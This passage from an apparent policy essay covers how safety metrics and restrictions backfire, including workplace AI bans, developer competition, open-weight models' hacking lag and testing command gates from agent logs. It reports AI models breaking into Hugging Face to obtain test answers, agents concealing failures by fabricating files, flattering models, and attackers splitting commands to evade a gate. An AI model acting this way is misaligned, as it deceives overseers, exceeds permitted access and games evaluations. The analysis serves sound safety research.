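People can game a reporting target, as Goodhart's law describes, but the target can also take up attention that a safeguard needs. Ancker and colleagues studied clinics that show how this could happen. A US government programme paid clinics for using electronic records in approved ways, and some of the clinics' reminders existed to meet the programme's quality measures. One of these reminders asked clinicians to record a patient's type of asthma.

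A reminder like the one for asthma can improve the clinic's figures whether or not it changes anyone's treatment. If extra reminders reduce acceptance, it may also make clinicians less likely to act on a vaccine reminder. If managers responded to the lower vaccination figures by adding another reminder, acceptance could fall further. The study documents the asthma reminder but doesn't isolate its effect on responses to other reminders. Clinicians who had met the programme's requirements accepted reminders at about the same rate as those who hadn't.

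In a more dramatic case, from AI evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test. A high score obtained that way would not have shown that they could solve the test's problems, although the break-in was good evidence that they could hack. In that case the models pursued the score, but a company can create the same problem among its staff by rewarding them for a low rate of harmful answers on a fixed set of test requests. Engineers can then train the model on those requests without improving its answers to similar ones.

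Users' approval can become a target too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve an agent's work too easily and the developer treats those approvals as signs of success. Training on them then favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which people check even less because they are easier to skim. The studies they cite support separate parts of this loop. In one, users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and in another, agents concealed their failures, such as by fabricating files. Mitchell and colleagues rightly call the full loop "potential", because showing that it exists would require evidence that careless approvals changed a later version of an agent.

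An organisation can also overlook bad news without anyone manipulating a metric. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites Kenneth Bamberger's argument that routines built for efficiency can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. At the invented company, a monthly report with boxes for bans and appeals has nowhere to record that a reviewer noticed an odd new kind of request.

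To guard against these problems, the company could repeat the outside recheck of randomly chosen bans every month and extend it to dismissed cases. Managers could use the ban count to plan staffing but keep it out of bonuses. The recheck would cost more than the count, but reviewers couldn't improve its results just by banning more people.

### Workplace bans and personal accounts

An employer may ban AI tools because it fears that staff will paste confidential data into them. Employees who find the tools useful can keep using them through personal accounts, which the employer can't monitor. The employer's logs then show no AI use, so managers conclude that the ban works and see no need to provide an approved tool. If a leak later reveals the hidden use, they may tighten the ban, which gives employees more reason to hide it.

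Such a ban can increase risk even if it reduces the use of AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 employees use AI through company accounts and 100 through personal ones. Each personal account carries one unit of risk, and each company account carries 0.2 because its data protection is better. After the ban, 120 of the company-account users stop using AI and the other 80 switch to personal accounts. The number of users falls from 300 to 180, but the total risk rises from 140 to 180 units.

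In the net-effect formula, d is 0.4 because 40% of the blocked activity continues, and h is 5 because that activity is five times as risky as before. d × h is therefore 2, and the ban makes things worse. If personal accounts were only twice as risky as company ones, d × h would be 0.8 and the ban would help a little.

If researchers surveyed staff only after the ban, they would find 180 people using personal accounts, but they couldn't distinguish the 80 who switched because of the ban from the 100 who were already using such accounts. Comparing firms with and without bans wouldn't solve this either, because a firm may have introduced its ban because it discovered staff using personal accounts. To show that bans cause the shift, researchers would need a difference-in-differences study that began before the ban.

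Some Claude Code users also work around a lighter restriction, permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts, and that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. These engineers were avoiding interruptions rather than a ban, and the account comes from the company that sells auto mode. It still suggests that employers could reduce workarounds by offering an approved tool that is nearly as convenient as the forbidden one. They could also survey staff anonymously before announcing a ban, to learn what they use AI for and to have a baseline.

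### Competition between developers

Pressure can also come from other companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, the policy included a pledge that Anthropic would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that a revision dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

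The argument for this condition is that one developer's pause doesn't stop the others. If Anthropic were level with a less careful rival, pausing could give that rival the lead without making the public safer. An absolute pledge isn't worth much if the company would abandon it under pressure, and a weaker pledge that it would keep may be more honest.

The argument against committing to pause only with a significant lead is that the commitment gives way under the pressure it was supposed to resist. If two developers following this rule are level, neither pauses, even if both consider their safeguards inadequate and would prefer that everyone paused. If one pulls ahead, it may pause, but only until the other catches up. A company that makes this commitment also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it has strong commercial reasons to think it isn't.

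The first argument shows why a unilateral pause may achieve little, and the second shows that conditional promises by individual companies are a poor substitute for an agreement that binds them all. The revised wording is direct evidence that competitors' progress now affects Anthropic's commitment. Showing a feedback loop between companies would also require evidence that other developers relaxed their own measures because of the revision.

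Rivalry had the opposite effect in September 2026. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*.

The same kind of loop can explain both events. Suppose each of two companies adjusts the strictness of its safeguards by half of any change the other makes. If one loosens by 10 points, the other loosens by 5, the first then loosens by another 2.5, and so on. The loop's gain is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the first company ends up 10/(1 − 0.25), or about 13.3 points, looser. If it had tightened by 10 points instead, it would have ended up about 13.3 points stricter.

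How strongly rivals respond probably depends on the measure. Hosting evaluators costs much less than halting development, and a company that refuses to match a popular commitment may seem to have something to hide. If one company pauses development, a rival has an immediate reason not to follow, because it can gain ground by continuing. Competition may therefore spread cheap, visible measures more readily than expensive ones.

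A pledge also has to be carried out. Evaluators could work inside the company but have no access to its most capable models, or they could report a danger that nobody has the job of acting on. The second problem is realistic, since several safety responsibilities have no named holder in AI developers' public documents. To keep the commitments from weakening, the companies could publish what evaluators may see, whom they report to and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Each company could then check that its rival was keeping its promise, which would make it easier to keep its own.

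### Registers that discipline the people who fill them in

Evidence from public algorithm registers suggests that a disclosure rule can influence an organisation even if few outsiders use the information disclosed. Auditors in Rotterdam concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. But de Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who found that registers can have a "disciplinary effect" on the organisations that complete them. In what Nieuwenhuizen calls a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", staff have to take stock of their algorithms, identify the risks and check that someone has dealt with them.

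This complicates Green's argument, because the same paperwork can both make a doubtful system look respectable and lead staff to find its faults. Which effect is larger probably depends on who fills in the form. An employee who has to ask the engineers when they last tested the software is more likely to uncover a problem than one who copies last year's answer.

The invented company could test for a disciplinary effect by recording what staff change while completing an entry, such as revoking an access key or rerunning a test. If several entries in a row lead to no changes, either the company's systems are in very good order or the staff have stopped looking for problems. Someone from another team could find out which by rechecking one entry from scratch.

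## Keeping a map accurate as AI systems change

A correct map can become wrong even if nobody at the company changes what they do. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, did not take control of the network in any run. Two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, and the faster one took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168.

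The test was easier than an attack on a real, well-guarded company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore didn't treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it did tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That seems right, because within a few releases models went from never succeeding at the test to always succeeding.

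Other parts of a map change at different speeds. A wording that gets past the classifier can spread through a forum in days, while a competing model may take months to catch up. Laws usually change more slowly. Kolt and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act itself to be difficult to amend, although regulators can change some of its provisions by quicker routes. A yearly review might suit the arrows that depend on the law, but it would miss most changes on the forum.

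### Dates, owners and triggers

The company can treat each arrow on the map as a claim that needs to be rechecked over time. For each arrow, it records when someone last checked it, the assumptions behind it, which indicator would change if those assumptions failed, and the name of the person responsible for monitoring that indicator. Preferably, that person's bonus should not depend on what the indicator shows.

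Some events should trigger a check before the scheduled date, such as a new model, a new tool permission (for example, letting the model run commands), a rival's release, an incident, or a change in the law or the usage policy. The company should write down in advance which arrows to recheck first after each event. For instance, a rival's release mainly affects the arrows about where refused users go, and probably doesn't change how carefully reviewers read.

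Sometimes a rival gives notice before releasing a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is long enough to book testers and choose which blocked tasks they will try.

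A full review after every release would be excessive, and owners would soon dismiss the reminders as clinicians dismiss alerts. With less work, testers could first try the same 50 blocked tasks on each new open-weight model. The owner would then open a full review only if the share of tasks they finish has changed by more than, say, 15 percentage points.

Here is the record for one arrow at the invented company, before and after it gave the model a new permission.

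| | 1 September 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | A ban ends the model's help before an attacker can finish | Marked "broken" for accounts with the new permission |
| Assumption | An attacker needs 48 hours with the model, and reviewers ban within 24 | Testers finish a practice break-in in 3 hours, and reviewers still take 24 |
| Indicator: hours to spare | 24 | −21 |
| Owner | Head of review | Head of review |
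| Reason for the check | Scheduled | On 5 November, the company let the model run commands itself |
| Decision | Keep the review team as it is | Suspend the permission for unverified accounts until software checks each command before it runs |

The reviewers were as fast and as accurate in November as in September, so neither the number of bans nor the share that were correct would have revealed the problem. The company should also keep the September column, because someone who saw only the November entry might blame the review team for being slow, when it had been fast enough for the product it was hired to review.

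### How long before a substitute appears

The most predictable reason for an arrow to expire in the map of the hacking restrictions is that an open-weight model catches up with the company's own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the leading models on average. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

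This definition of catching up is lenient, because an open-weight model qualified if it came out ahead in at least 5% of comparisons on resampled test scores. When the researchers required the best estimate of its score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. They also warn that such comparisons may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

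Epoch's index combines many subjects, and hacking may not follow the average. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks testing particular skills. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers these results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

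CAISI, a US government body, also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to a February 2026 model at hacking but to a December 2025 model overall, a lag of about four months in hacking and six months overall. An analyst who used a general index would have expected attackers to wait about two months longer for this level of hacking ability than they did.

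#### The expiry calculation

Suppose that a restriction cuts harm by 60% while no substitute exists, and by 30% once an equal one appears after five months. Over the first year, the average cut is

(5 × 60% + 7 × 30%) / 12 = 42.5%.

This assumes that the restriction starts on the day the company releases its model, when no other available model is as capable. It also assumes that attackers would attempt the same amount of harm every month, that the substitute is as good for their purposes, and that they switch to it immediately. The 30% is the partly offset case of the net-effect formula, in which half of the blocked activity continues.

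Under the same assumptions, a lag of L months, up to 12, gives an average cut of 30% + 30% × L/12. A four-month lag gives 40% and a seven-month lag gives 47.5%, so each extra month adds 2.5 points. The share of blocked activity that moves to the substitute matters more. If 90% moved instead of half, the later cut would be 6%, and the average with a five-month lag would fall to 28.5%.

The 42.5% figure is for the first year as a whole, and the restriction doesn't have that effect in any single month. A manager deciding at the end of the year whether to renew the restriction should use 30%, its effect by then. If the company has released a stronger model in the meantime, the timeline starts over, but only for attacks that need the new model's abilities.

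#### Why the lag need not hold

An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job, which may be much weaker than the best one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who wants to do this no longer has to wait for open-weight models to catch up, however far those models lag on a general index.

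The frontier can also move suddenly. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Later results point in different directions:

- In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American hacking evaluation, where the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.
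- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.
- In simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%, as Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays from WIRED.

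The tests differ too much to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The company's own 50 tasks are a better guide to its restriction.

Developers can lengthen the lag on purpose. The Chinese company Moonshot says it removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want an open-weight model to extend the frontier of hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions. The model still beat its predecessor, and nobody has independently verified the scores. China has also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, which could delay a substitute or keep it from foreign users.

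Lower prices could undermine another assumption, that attackers attempt the same amount of harm every month. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either of two older closed models. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can make many more attempts.

### Testing a change before it runs

According to the November record, the company needs software that checks each command. Before switching it on, managers will want to know how much harm it would prevent, but they have only a log of what the model did without it. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out to what extent one can estimate this for AI agents from such a log.

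In their setting, a second model scores the risk of each command, and a gate uses the score to decide whether the command runs. They replay each logged session under the new rule until the rule would first have acted differently. There are three possibilities:

- **The new rule never acts differently.** The log already contains the result.
- **The new rule ends the session.** The company decides how to value a stopped session, for instance as a failed task. The log must also show whether any harm came before the stop.
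- **The new rule refuses the command but lets the agent try again.** The log can't show what the agent would have done next, because nobody had ever refused it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the company has 1,000 logged sessions and wants harm in no more than 2% of them. A gate that allows retries would have changed nothing in 940 sessions, 9 of which were harmful, and would have refused a command in the other 60. With the gate, anywhere from 9 to 69 sessions could have been harmful, or 0.9% to 6.9%, so the company can't tell from the log whether the gate would meet the 2% limit. If engineers had saved the state of the system at each refusal point, they could rerun those 60 sessions from there. If 6 turned out harmful, the total would be 15, or 1.5%, which is within the limit, though this doesn't account for chance or for differences between the reruns and live conditions.

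Zhao and colleagues found much the same in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. A log of 7,200 sessions was not enough to decide on either of two gates that allowed retries. Rerunning only the sessions that each gate blocked led to the same decisions as live tests, and took half as many calls to the agent as a live test of suitable size would have. For gates that end the session, the highest harm rate they had to allow for was up to 2.5 times greater when the log recorded only whether harm had occurred than when it also recorded the step. The company therefore has to decide what to log, and which states to save, before it knows which change it will want to assess.

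The method assumes that installing the gate changes nothing else, including users' behavior, and that the agent doesn't anticipate the gate. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate, their predictions no longer matched the live results. For the hacking restrictions, the assumption about users is harder to accept, because attackers who notice the gate will try splitting a command into harmless-looking parts. A replay is good evidence of the gate's effects when it is first installed, but predicting its effects after users respond requires the map and paid testers who know the gate exists.

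### Learning while the measure changes

Michael Quinn Patton, an American evaluation researcher, developed an approach called developmental evaluation for programmes that keep changing. Evaluators usually help improve a programme until it is stable and then judge the finished version. Patton had planned to do this for a leadership programme in Minnesota, but its staff wanted to keep adapting it. In developmental evaluation, the evaluator works with the team, collects data as the programme changes, and brings the findings to the meetings where people decide what to do next.

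At the invented company, an evaluator could attend the meetings where engineers adjust the blocking score and write down the reason for each change and its expected effect, which are hard to reconstruct six months later. But this would make the evaluator less independent, because someone who helped choose the score may be reluctant to report that it was a mistake. Any public claim that the restrictions work should therefore come from someone outside the team.

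Adaptive management comes from ecology, where managers have to set rules for fisheries and forests that they only partly understand. They treat each rule as a test of their assumptions, monitor the results and adjust. Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules using several competing population models, and each year it gives more weight to those that better predicted the latest count. The company could weight rival maps the same way. If it gives two maps equal weight, and the next month's figures are four times as likely under the first as under the second, the first map's weight rises from 50% to 80%.

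Kolt and colleagues recommend adaptive management for AI governance, with rules that respond to new information while society's overall goals stay the same. They note that prominent frameworks already provide for revision but don't specify what information should lead to one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, calls its risk framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews. Kolt and colleagues don't consider this vagueness a defect in itself, because a rule that tries to anticipate every contingency will fail. That is a fair argument about legislation, but a company can, with little effort, specify what information will trigger a revision and still schedule reviews to catch anything else.

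A dynamic safety case ties evidence to action more closely than either approach. An ordinary safety case is fixed when it is written. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the dynamic kind in 2015, with an example from aviation, to keep the argument connected to data from the system in use. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim that relies on it loses its support, and so does every conclusion that rests on that claim.

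In the November record, "hours to spare" could be such an indicator, with a limit of zero. Once testers finished in 3 hours, the claim that bans come in time would fail, and so would the company's argument for letting unverified accounts run commands. The company would then have to suspend the permission or find another argument for it. An indicator like this is quicker and harder to ignore than an evaluator's advice, but it works only for dangers that someone thought to measure. An evaluator might notice that customers had begun sharing accounts even if no indicator tracked it.

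### Drafting maps with AI

Revising a map takes staff time, and language models can do some of the drafting. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on causal diagrams for system dynamics, a field that uses causal loop diagrams and simulation. One set of tests checked whether a model could turn written statements of cause and effect into correctly signed arrows, and the other checked whether it followed the user's instructions about the diagram.

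GPT-4.5-preview had the best overall score, 92.9%, and o1 scored 100% on turning text into arrows. GPT-4o found all the causal links but had trouble with plus signs when the text described a decrease. "When reviewers have less time, they catch fewer attackers" needs a plus sign, though a reader who sees "less" and "fewer" may expect a minus. This also often confuses people new to these diagrams.

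These models are long out of date, so their scores don't measure how well current models perform. The type of error still matters, because a single wrong sign turns a balancing loop into a reinforcing one. If a tool had a 93% chance of getting each arrow right, independently of the others, it would get all five arrows of the departure loop right only about 70% of the time. Before relying on a current model, the company could have staff agree on the correct arrows for 30 sentences about its own measure, half of them describing decreases, and then test the model on those sentences.

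A perfect score on such a test would show that the model can read the text, but not that the text is true. If the reviewers all share a mistake, the model will copy it into the map. Schoenberg and colleagues also warn that AI-built maps may leave out people who publish little online, such as children and older adults. The clinic would be easy to miss on the hacking map for the same reason.

They also warn that easier tools may lead fewer people to take part in the thinking. This is a real drawback, since mapping is useful partly because staff discover that they disagree. It would be sensible for the AI model to read incident reports, forum posts and policy changes each week and list the arrows they might affect, and for the owners to then decide what to change.

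### Revision and the loss of a baseline

Frequent revision keeps a map current, but it can make the safety measure impossible to evaluate. If engineers change the classifier in March, the blocking score in May and the definition of misuse in July, nobody can say in December which change helped, or even whether misuse fell. Patton's Minnesota clients accepted this because they cared more about improving the programme than about proving that a particular version worked. A company that tells the public or a regulator that its restrictions reduce harm can't give up that proof so easily.

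It is better to revise the map whenever the evidence changes and to revise the measurements rarely. The wording of the harm, the main outcome and a few indicators can stay the same for a year while the arrows around them change. Freezing everything for a year would solve the measurement problem, but it would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed and produce an accurate evaluation of an obsolete policy. Engineers can hold the classifier steady during a 12-week staged rollout, but they should still fix any dangerous vulnerability and record the date, so that evaluators can analyse the weeks before and after the repair separately.

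Sometimes an indicator goes out of date. Using the old and new versions together for one month is enough to connect their results, and requires only one extra test. Suppose the company's test set of harmful requests is two years old, and the classifier blocks 90% of it in June. Engineers write a harder set and use it from July, when the classifier blocks 76%. Comparing only these two figures would make the classifier seem much worse. If the engineers had also run the new set in June and found that the classifier blocked 72% of it, they would know that the classifier had improved by four percentage points on the harder requests.

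Old versions of the map are also worth keeping, along with their predictions, so that the company can count how many came true. If a map has needed 12 revisions in a year and got 4 of its last 20 predictions right, the company shouldn't use it to allocate the budget, even if the latest version looks convincing.
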